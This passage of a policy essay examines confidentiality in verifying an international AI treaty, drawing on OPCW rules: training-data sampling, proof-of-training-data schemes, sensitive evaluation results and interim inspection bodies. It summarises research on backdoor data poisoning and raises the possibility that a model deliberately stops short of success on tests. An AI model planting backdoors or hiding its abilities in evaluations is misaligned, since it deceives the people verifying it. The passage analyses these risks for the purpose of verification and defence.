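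The agreement must also specify who sees the result. Under the OPCW's rule on derived documents, even a passing result would be classified as Highly Protected, so the members would need to agree beforehand that all of them could see it. They would need to decide separately who should learn the details of a failure.

A check can fail because of a hardware fault rather than cheating. Based on failure rates that Meta reported for its own training, *Fingerprinting* estimates that a cluster of 200,000 chips would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. After a failed check, the verifier could ask for an explanation, repeat the test, demand closer access or ask the operator to pause the cluster. Closer access exposes more secrets, so a hostile verifier could exploit an ordinary fault to learn them. An operator could also blame faults for missing evidence. The agreement needs to specify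 how many unexplained failures justify each step and who decides.

Technical experts can estimate error rates, but governments have to decide how much doubt to accept. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists did not set either number. More inspections would have given more assurance but also more opportunities for spying. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests, which would have required the inspections.

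## Training data and evaluation results

Even if a model's weights never leave the developer's computers, inspectors may need to know what data went into the model and how it performed in tests. Training datasets are far too large to memorise, but they contain other people's secrets and sometimes evidence of lawbreaking. An evaluation result may be a single sentence that an inspector can't help remembering, and it is often what other governments joined the agreement to learn.

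### What a verifier would look for in the data

Verifiers may want to know how much data a developer used because it helps them estimate the size of a training run. A common estimate is six operations per parameter per token. At that rate, a model with 100 billion parameters would reach the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in MIRI's draft treaty after about 1.7 trillion tokens. A developer that declared only half its data could make a run of twice the limit look legal.

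Verifiers may also need to know what the training data contains. Baker and colleagues list rules that governments might adopt, including limits on military models. A treaty could define a military model partly by whether its developers trained it on weapons data. For a safety test, verifiers may need to confirm that the questions were not in the training data.

Random sampling can test claims about the bulk of the data without exposing much of it. The developer gives the verifier a hash of every record, and the verifier picks hashes without knowing which records they represent. The developer then presents those records in a secure room on its own premises. As with computing logs, a few hundred random picks would probably expose a violation that affected 1% of the records. Baker and colleagues also propose that the developer show where sampled records came from, for instance by giving their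 position in a public dataset. They warn that someone could have planted a hidden message in that dataset beforehand.

Sampling is much worse at finding rare records, and a few records can matter a great deal. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that an attacker needed roughly the same number of malicious documents to create a backdoor however large the dataset was. If 250 of 100 million documents were malicious, a random sample of 10,000 would have about a 2.5% chance of containing one, and the inspector might not recognise it.

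An on-site search can find rare records if the verifier knows what to look for. A program compares every record with the verifier's list of forbidden texts and reports only the number of matches. It would find exact copies but could miss a translation or a paraphrase. The list may be dangerous, so the developer shouldn't see it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed running the search on a sealed cluster that reports only a pass, which could let both sides keep their secrets.

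Either method could expose private information about people who have nothing to do with the treaty. Training data may include medical questions that users typed into a chatbot, and an inspector who sampled them would have to read them. A search program that reports only counts intrudes less. Baker and colleagues also suggest letting the owners of sensitive data keep their own copies, or deleting data after a few days if no discrepancy turns up. Quick deletion protects privacy, but the evidence would be gone if someone raised a doubt a month later.

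### Proving which data trained a model

A search proves little if the developer presents a clean dataset but trained on a different one. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, named this problem "Proof-of-Training-Data" and proposed a partial solution in which the developer gives the verifier a transcript of the training run, containing the data, code and saved checkpoints.

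The developer must first compute a random seed from the hashes of all the data. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the training records, so changing one bit of any record scrambles the order. This makes it impractical to finish a forbidden run and then compose an innocent dataset that leads to the same weights.

The verifier then uses the fact that a model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it. For a record *d* and a checkpoint *W*, Choi and colleagues define memorisation as

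M(*d*, *W*) = average loss on unseen texts − loss on *d*,

where loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. On average, M should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on a batch of records. If it doesn't, the developer may have skipped the batch or invented the checkpoint. The verifier can settle the matter by repeating the training between two checkpoints.

Choi and colleagues tested this mainly on GPT-2, with 124 million parameters and 18,000 training steps. Applying the new tests to 1% of the data took 1.3% as much computing as the original training. The checks exposed a transcript combined from two different runs and flagged records that the developer had claimed to use but left out. Secret additions were harder to find, because the verifier can't test for texts it doesn't know about. Repeating a stretch of training exposed additions as small as 5%, but the verifier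 had to choose the right stretch. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition in a few places would go undetected, as would a planted backdoor. Their method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model generates training material as it goes and nobody can fix the order beforehand.

The proposal leaves confidentiality to later work. The verifier gets the data, code and weights, and the developer has to trust it to keep them safe, although Choi and colleagues suggest that an isolated cluster could reduce the risk. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust to manage training data, considered outside verifiers with a legal duty of secrecy, much like that of OPCW staff.

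*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that reveals much less to the verifier, who can learn that a developer used undeclared data without learning what the data were. At every training update, the system records a hash of the data and a compact fingerprint of the weights. It then replays about 1% of the updates, chosen at random, to check them. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, it caught additions, omissions and substitutions almost every time, provided they were large enough to poison a model effectively. It slowed training by up to 19%.

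The weakness is that a disguised program on the trainer's own computers produces the record, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't tamper with it. That may be reasonable for researchers competing on a public leaderboard, the use they built the system for, but a government with a capable intelligence service might well be able to forge or alter the record.

Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust that program. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes a scheme called ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to its dataset and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later request other calculations on the hidden material, such as how many records came from a banned source. The obstacle is again the amount of computation required. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training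 step of an image-recognition model. At that pace, proving GPT-2's 18,000 steps would take more than six months. *ZKPROV* (2025) focuses on proving where the data came from instead of proving the whole training process.

A developer can also prove how it protected personal data. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), it can prove that it added a declared amount of random noise during training, which limits what the model can reveal about any one record. Liang and colleagues put the time for a related proof on a standard set of small images at around 100 hours.

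The UN Scientific Advisory Board says verifiers could check the origin of training data now or in the near future. This looks optimistic for a leading model, because Liu and Sharma's largest test model is tiny by 2026 standards, and even an accurate record of the data doesn't show whether 250 of the documents are malicious.

### When inspectors find an unrelated crime

An inspector searching training data for weapons texts might find thousands of pirated novels. The novels have nothing to do with the treaty, so the OPCW's rules on irrelevant information would require the inspector to stay silent about them.

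Developers would insist that inspectors keep what they find in training data confidential. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A developer with similar files would be unlikely to show them to inspectors who might tell the authors. The inspectors would then lose their evidence about weapons, and the authors would be no better off. Confidentiality is still hard on the authors, who can't sue over copying they never hear about.

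Confidentiality is much harder to defend when inspectors find evidence of a more serious crime. In 2023 researchers at Stanford University found links to child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train image generators. National law may require people who find such material to report it. A treaty could list a few crimes that inspectors must report to the host country's authorities and to nobody else. The list should be short, because every addition gives a hostile government another pretext for wider searches. Reporting would also be of little use if the host government was responsible for the crime.

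A program that searches only for the agreed weapons texts avoids most of these dilemmas, because no inspector sees the novels. It would also ignore the abuse images, and deliberately designing it that way is uncomfortable.

Court orders are a separate risk to confidentiality. Treaties commonly make an international organisation's archives inviolable, so a judge could not normally order an AI verification body to hand over its files, but could order the developer to hand over its own. In 2025 an American court hearing copyright claims by the New York Times and other publishers ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted. A duty to store training data for inspectors would create similar evidence. Liu and Sharma's records would be especially useful to a publisher because they are designed to show whether a particular text was in the data. Keeping records on site makes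 them safer from foreign spies but leaves them within reach of the host country's courts.

Article VII(6) of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets governments use confidential data only for treaty purposes, but national law can be looser. The US law that implements the Convention exempts companies' confidential information from freedom-of-information requests, but it lets federal agencies use that information to enforce other laws (22 U.S.C. § 6744).

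An AI treaty could require its members to keep inspection records out of unrelated court cases. This protection should cover only records that exist because of the treaty, such as the list of samples an inspector chose. If it also covered the underlying data, a developer could keep a pirated library out of authors' copyright lawsuits by declaring it to the inspectors.

### Results that are dangerous to know

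Other governments need at least some version of an AI model's evaluation results to judge compliance, and the OPCW's rules would entitle them to it. A chemical plant can keep its flow diagram in a locked cabinet because other governments don't need the diagram for that purpose.

An evaluation result can reveal that a model is useful for making a weapon. If a report showed that a named model had guided untrained people through a step in growing a pathogen where beginners usually fail, a terrorist group would learn which model to use and which step to ask about, and an intelligence service would learn whose weights to steal. Removing the details helps, but an intelligence service could still choose its target if it knew only that a named model had failed a biological weapons safety test.

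A successful answer on a cybersecurity test may be a working attack, which is more dangerous than a score. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that Claude Mythos Preview found on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was then a candidate for a US standard. The search took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work needed to recover a secret key from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to break.

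Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain symmetry in HAWK's mathematics could attack the scheme, but they hadn't established whether finding one was feasible. A specialist who heard only that the model had found such a symmetry would know where to look. So even a one-sentence summary without technical details could have given away much of the discovery.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published the attack on 28 July. It also gave advance copies to the US government and companies. No deployed system used HAWK, so the delay put nobody's data at risk. If HAWK had already been protecting bank payments and the model had found the attack during a treaty test, the outcome could have been different. Under a rule that sent full results to every member, dozens of intelligence services would have learned how to forge signatures before the banks could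 replace the scheme. Anthropic leaves open what researchers should do when a model breaks cryptography in everyday use.

Even the news that an attack exists can help a rival. When Anthropic asked Claude to attack a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, Claude ended its first runs by reporting that there was nothing easy to find. It succeeded only after a researcher pushed it to keep looking for new ideas. A rival who knew someone had succeeded would have more reason to keep funding the search.

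Results can also move share prices. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally left unpublished documents where anyone could find them. Fortune (2026) reported that a draft blog post described a new model, Claude Mythos, which the company believed posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks. Shares in American cybersecurity companies fell sharply the next day, according to Sharecast News (2026).

An inspector who had known the test result a week earlier could have made money without trading the developer's shares. An AI verification body would need a broader duty to disclose financial interests than the OPCW's, because such a result can affect companies that its inspectors never deal with.

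### One test in three versions

Suppose a test has 40 tasks, each requiring the model to break into a copy of a widely used program through a flaw that the program's makers have not yet fixed. Under the agreement, a developer must add safeguards before release if its model succeeds at more than 10 tasks. The model succeeds at 9, so it passes. The verification body could report this result in three versions.

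| Version | What it contains | What its readers can verify | What they cannot verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to all States | A hash of the model, the name and date of the test, and the word "pass" | That the notice is genuine and its hash matches the declared model | How hard the tasks were, how close the result was, and whether the scoring was right |
| Summary for a few cleared officials | The score of 9 out of 40, results by type of software, and the time, tools and attempts allowed | Whether the reported test was demanding, and how the model compares with earlier ones | Whether the score matches what the model actually did |
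| Full transcripts kept on site | Every instruction, action and answer | Whether each success or failure was real, and whether equipment broke down | Whether the model concealed an ability without leaving any sign |

The notice doesn't show how narrow the pass was. If the model's true success rate were 9 in 40, a new set of equally hard tasks would result in a fail about 28% of the time. A State might reasonably want to know this before relying on the result.

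Liang and colleagues offer a way to check a model's score without trusting the inspectorate's arithmetic. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor reveals the questions, then produces a proof of the score. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the main calculations took 131 seconds to prove and less than half a second to check. But a State needs the questions to check the proof, and here they include 40 programs with unfixed flaws, which should not be sent to every government. The method also measures how well a model predicts a given text, which is very different from testing it over hours of work with hacking tools.

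A failing result would be more awkward to announce, because every government would learn at once that a named model was good at breaking into computers. The body could hold the notice back until the developer had added safeguards, but it would need to set a deadline, or a slow developer could delay the notice indefinitely.

The cleared officials might come from the United States, China and three countries without a leading developer. They could see whether the model had one attempt at each task or ten, and a pass is more reassuring if the model had ten. They would also learn what sort of software the model breaks into most easily. Grouping the results would hide individual programs, but with only 40 tasks, the programs in a group of two or three might be easy to guess.

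A reader needs the transcripts to judge whether the 31 failures were real, because the model might have deliberately stopped just short of success, or a crashed program might have spoiled a run. Even the transcripts may not settle the question, since Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of evaluation is at an early stage.

Reading every transcript may also be impossible. Claude produced a billion tokens in the work on AES, or about 750 million words. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 25 years to finish. Two Anthropic researchers took nearly a month to become confident that the resulting method was correct. On-site readers would have to sample the transcripts or use an AI system to pick out the important passages.

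The body could include hashes of the summary and the transcripts in its notice to all States. A reader on site could then confirm that nobody had edited the transcripts since the notice went out. Governments that saw only the word "pass" would still depend on other people's judgement, but the body could also report in the notice how many readers disagreed with the result.

### Publish or keep secret?

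The public has a strong claim to evaluation results, because people use these models and would suffer if a bad judgement let a dangerous one through. Outside researchers also need results to find mistakes in the tests, and they cannot find weaknesses in a test that is kept secret. Designers of candidate cryptographic standards likewise publish their schemes so that outsiders can attack them, and Anthropic notes that one earlier candidate, SIKE, turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop.

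Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because findings could reveal trade secrets. The concern is legitimate, since a detailed evaluation can show how a developer built its safeguards. But the same control would also let a company withhold embarrassing results.

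Governments can be just as reluctant to disclose how they test AI models. The United States has kept most of its voluntary testing framework secret. After the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued, the government released 132 pages of records in September 2026. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the release revealed the framework "very partly". The administration then declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders can't judge how demanding a test is without knowing how it works.

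Still, publishing everything would be reckless, and the right amount of secrecy depends on the danger. A software flaw becomes much less dangerous once users have installed the repair, so the body could publish the details after a delay. Security researchers often allow 90 days. Instructions for growing a pathogen never become safe, so the body should keep them secret. News that could move share prices is unfair when a few people learn it first, so the body should release it to everyone at the same time.

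Test questions have to stay secret while they are in use, but the body could publish old ones when it replaces them. Researchers could then criticise the test, though too late to change the results it had already produced.

A sensible default would be to publish the result and the method, and to give a reason for anything left out. The developer could propose omissions but should not have the final say. The inspectorate should not decide alone either, because it might be tempted to hide a test it had botched. An outside reviewer with access to the transcripts could decide whether a proposed omission protected the public or only the people who had run the test.

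## Writing confidentiality rules before a treaty takes effect

An inspectorate needs confidentiality rules before it receives any confidential data, because it can't take back what it has already disclosed. The OPCW's founders had a little over four years to write theirs. The Convention opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993 and took effect on 29 April 1997, according to the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI (1997). At the signing ceremony, governments created a Preparatory Commission, which first met in The Hague that February, according to the OPCW Preparatory Commission's *Report of the Preparatory Commission* (1993). Its job was to prepare the budget, staff, manuals and rules that the OPCW would need from its first day, and it had no power to carry out inspections itself.

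### From first draft to adoption

The Commission's Expert Group on Confidentiality began work in January 1994. The OPCW's *Index of Official Documents of the Preparatory Commission* shows that the group wrote the Policy on Confidentiality in stages. It drafted the classification system in March and the procedures for releases and breaches in May. In July it discussed four more topics, including how staff should handle confidential information and who should sit on the dispute panel, but reached no conclusion on any of them. The group did not finish the handling rules until December, when it also warned that protecting secrets irrelevant to an inspection must not delay the inspection.

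On 23 June 1995 the group, under Antony Taubman of Australia, completed a combined draft. The OPCW Preparatory Commission adopted it with amendments on 27 July and decided to apply it to its own work at once, adapted as its different role required, according to its *Report of the Commission* (1995). By then only 32 countries had ratified the Convention, which needed 65 to take effect.

The rules were therefore in use for 21 months before the treaty took effect. In January 1996, for example, another expert group approved a draft letter of appointment for trainee inspectors that came with a secrecy agreement. Using the text also gave governments time to notice mistakes. In December 1995 the Commission corrected a clerical error by changing one "should" to "shall", which turned a recommendation into a duty. The Conference adopted the Policy on 16 May 1997, 17 days after the treaty took effect.

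### What the drafters left open

Compensation for leaks was the hardest question. In December 1994 the Commission's secretariat suggested that each government should compensate people on its own territory for leaks by OPCW staff, since the OPCW would not be liable. The expert group discussed this in February 1995, but by June nobody had made a further proposal, and the group left it for more study. The United States later did roughly what the secretariat had suggested, under its own law.

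The group also failed to settle which country would prosecute a staff member who had lost immunity, or what should happen if two countries claimed jurisdiction. Delegations agreed on basic rules for the Confidentiality Commission, which hears disputes over leaks, but India recorded reservations. Several delegations insisted that the commission's membership not become a model for other OPCW bodies.

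The expert group of the OPCW's Preparatory Commission stressed in its report that adopting the Policy would not make the questions of prosecution and compensation less urgent. Both are still open in the 2017 version, which leaves them to governments. Once governments had a Policy they could work with, they had less reason to finish the difficult parts. Developers should therefore insist on an answer about compensation before they give an AI verification body any data, because they will have less bargaining power afterwards.

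Other gaps did little or no harm. Nobody had yet decided how to organise the Secretariat, so the drafters wrote "designated confidentiality unit" where the Policy needed an office's name and promised in a footnote to fill it in. They left the marking, filing and storage of documents to directives from the Director-General. The Confidentiality Commission drafted its own detailed procedures in the autumn of 1997, according to OPCW (1997), and the Conference approved them that December. The Commission therefore had no finished procedure for handling a government's complaint during the treaty's first seven months.

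### Why the order mattered

The Convention gave its first members 30 days to declare their chemical weapons and relevant industrial sites, so the first declarations were due on 29 May 1997. If the Conference had started drafting the Policy when it first met that month, members would have had to submit their declarations years before there were rules to protect the information in them.

Some evidence suggests that the lack of rules held governments back. In late 1994 the Commission's head reported that practice declarations would inevitably be late because of uncertainty about the security of the computer system that would hold the data. The experts drafting a model agreement for weapons storage sites also put off writing its confidentiality section until the Policy was complete.

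This shows only delay. There appears to be no record of a government refusing to declare a site because the OPCW lacked rules, and countries that had joined the Convention had no legal right to refuse. But countries could wait to join. The United States ratified four days before the Convention took effect, and Russia about six months after, so the two countries with the largest stockpiles saw the draft Policy before they committed. Both had other reasons to wait, including domestic politics and the cost of destroying their weapons.

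An interim AI body would depend much more on having its rules ready, because nobody would be obliged to give it anything.

### What an interim AI body could accept

Suppose a group of governments signed an AI agreement and set up an interim body while their parliaments considered it. Without a treaty in force, the body could still require its staff to sign secrecy agreements, record who opened each file, and decline to collect what it didn't need. It could not require member governments to protect what it sent them. It would also need an agreement with its host country, as the Preparatory Commission had with the Netherlands, or a court might order it to hand over its files.

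The body could accept more sensitive data as its protections improved.

| What is in place | What the body could accept |
|---|---|
| A staff and an office, but no agreed rules | Published documents and invented practice data |
| Adopted rules, signed secrecy agreements and a host-country agreement | Hashes of models and training logs; national totals of AI chips; reports of flaws that developers have already fixed |
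| A security test by outsiders and several successful trial inspections | The total computing used in a training run; chip numbers by region; summaries of evaluation results |
| A treaty in force | Whatever the treaty requires, examined on the developer's premises where possible |

Hashes are the most useful data to collect early. A developer could deposit hashes of its training logs, with random data added, from the day the body adopted its rules. If the treaty took effect three years later, inspectors could check that nobody had rewritten the logs in the meantime, though the developer would have to store the original logs until then. If the treaty never took effect, the body would hold only short codes that reveal nothing.

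The interim body should refuse to accept the weights of unreleased models, full training data, the exact locations of data centres, and any test transcript that contains a working attack. It would be about as attractive to thieves as a permanent inspectorate and probably less secure. It would also have less use for the data, because it could not order an inspection or penalise a violation.

Under voluntary disclosure, the first country to disclose also gives its rivals information without getting any in return, and they could even adjust their own figures after seeing it. To prevent this, each government could deposit only a hash of its chip declaration and hand over the declaration itself once an agreed number of others had made deposits. The Preparatory Commission used a similar threshold for its 1996 budget. It split the budget into two parts and would not ask members to pay the second,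 55% of the total, until the 65th country had ratified.

The body also needs to decide at the start what will happen to its files. In December 1996 the Preparatory Commission's members were working on a protocol to transfer its records to the OPCW. An AI developer that trusted a small interim staff might not want its data to pass to a permanent organisation with different members, so the body should ask for consent to the transfer when it receives the data. It should also set a date for destroying everything if the treaty fails. Otherwise it could hold the data for decades. The preparatory commission for the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty has existed for about thirty years because the treaty has not taken effect.

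### Trial inspections with nothing to steal

An interim body could practise on models that contain no secrets before it handled real ones. A large open-weight model would suit most trials because anyone can already download it, but it needs as much storage and the same kind of chips as a secret model. The organisers could add invented secrets, such as a fake customer list or a made-up training technique. After the practice inspection, a separate team would try to recover them from the inspectors' notes, equipment and report. If each inspector had seen slightly different invented facts, the team could also work out who had leaked one.

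In some trials, the hosts should plant a violation, such as a false entry in a training log, without telling the inspectors which trials have one. Otherwise the trials, like the British chemical exercises, would not show whether inspectors could detect cheating. The teams should include citizens of rival countries, since an American host may behave differently when one of the inspectors is Chinese.

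Trials could also show how the body copes with an emergency. Someone could copy the practice weights without warning and time how long the staff took to notice, cut off access and tell the owner. If that took three days, the body would find out without having exposed a real model. It would also be useful to produce a one-word test result and count the approvals it needed before other governments could read it.

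A run of trials without a leak would be weaker evidence of security than it seemed. An inspectorate that leaked something in one inspection out of ten would still have a 4% chance of completing thirty trials without a leak. If it leaked in one out of fifty, the chance would be 55%. The trials would also expose carelessness more reliably than espionage. The body could invite intelligence services to try to steal the practice weights, but the services would be unwise to reveal their best methods to get a file that anyone can download.

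### Does AI change too fast?

A possible objection is that rules written four years before a treaty takes effect would be useless for AI. The OPCW's amendments are a fair test of this objection because they show which parts of its rulebook became outdated over two decades.

OPCW (2017) amended the Policy to remove a reference to "disks, tapes and diskettes" and replace photographic negatives with digital images. It also gave governments that host fact-finding missions the same rights as those that host ordinary inspections. Such missions had been working in Syria for three years by then, so the written rule had fallen behind practice. But the Policy's broad definition of information and its factors for deciding what is confidential are almost unchanged since the 1995 draft. The reference to diskettes did little harm because it gave them only as an example of "any computer storage and processing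 medium", which already included memory sticks.

AI rules would probably age in a similar way, with general duties lasting much longer than lists of devices. Numerical thresholds are riskier than lists. Suppose a rule gave the strongest protection to the records of any training run that used more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. If the computing needed for a given performance kept halving every eight months, then after four years a developer could reach the same performance with a sixty-fourth as much, or about 1.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. The rule would no longer give the strongest protection to the records of an equally capable model. A rule based on the damage a leak could do, like the OPCW's classification levels, would not become outdated in this way, though officials would have to keep reassessing the damage.

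The sceptic is right that amendments can be slow. According to OPCW (2005), the Executive Council asked for a review of the Policy in February 2000 and the Confidentiality Commission made its recommendations in January 2001, but the Conference did not adopt the resulting changes until November 2005. At the pace Andersson Sundén and colleagues give for AI, capabilities would have shifted three to eleven times between the request and the adoption. Yet the changes were hardly controversial. For instance, they filled in the name of the Office of Confidentiality and Security and limited some computer protections to the part of the system that held confidential data.

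The 2017 amendments followed the same formal route, from the Director-General through the Council to the Conference, and took five months from the Director-General's report on them. The procedure therefore allows fairly quick changes when governments want them. Five months would still be too long if someone had just found a way to extract weights from a widely used chip.

### Treaty, policy or directive

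The Confidentiality Annex, in the treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists, requires a classification system but allows for "the necessary flexibility in its implementation". This flexibility is why the OPCW has rules that different people can change at different speeds.

| Type of rule | Who can change it | Speed | What an AI agreement could put there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty text | Governments, if none votes against and all those in favour ratify | Years, if ever | Duties of staff and governments; liability; limits on taking custody of weights |
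| Policy | The Conference | Five months to almost six years so far | Classification levels; access rules; the data allowed at each stage |
| Directive | The Director-General | Possibly days | Encryption methods; approved devices; the response to a newly found flaw |

The Convention has a faster procedure for technical changes to its annexes, but this procedure does not apply to the parts of the Confidentiality Annex on general principles and on protecting sensitive sites during inspections. A company can therefore be fairly sure that these protections will last even if governments change their minds. Mistakes would also be hard to correct, so the fixed text of an AI treaty should specify as few numbers and technologies as possible.

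Directives are quick but risky because one person can issue them. The Director-General must report changes to them in the annual report on confidentiality, so governments may not learn of a bad change until months later. After the Douma leak, few of the OPCW's critics would have wanted the Director-General to have more freedom to rewrite secrecy rules.

An AI agreement could let its Director-General tighten security at once but require the Conference's approval to loosen it. The Director-General could then ban a faulty chip the same day. This power can't extend to withholding results that members are entitled to see, or a Director-General could hide an embarrassing finding on security grounds. An emergency directive could also lapse after 90 days unless the Council confirmed it.

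Developers would also want a promise that data they gave under strict rules would stay under those rules even if the Conference later relaxed them. The OPCW already needs a government's consent to lower the classification of information that government supplied. Extending this consent requirement to every handling rule would leave the AI body with different sets of rules for different files, which would be inconvenient. Without it, though, few developers would volunteer anything while the rules were still changing.
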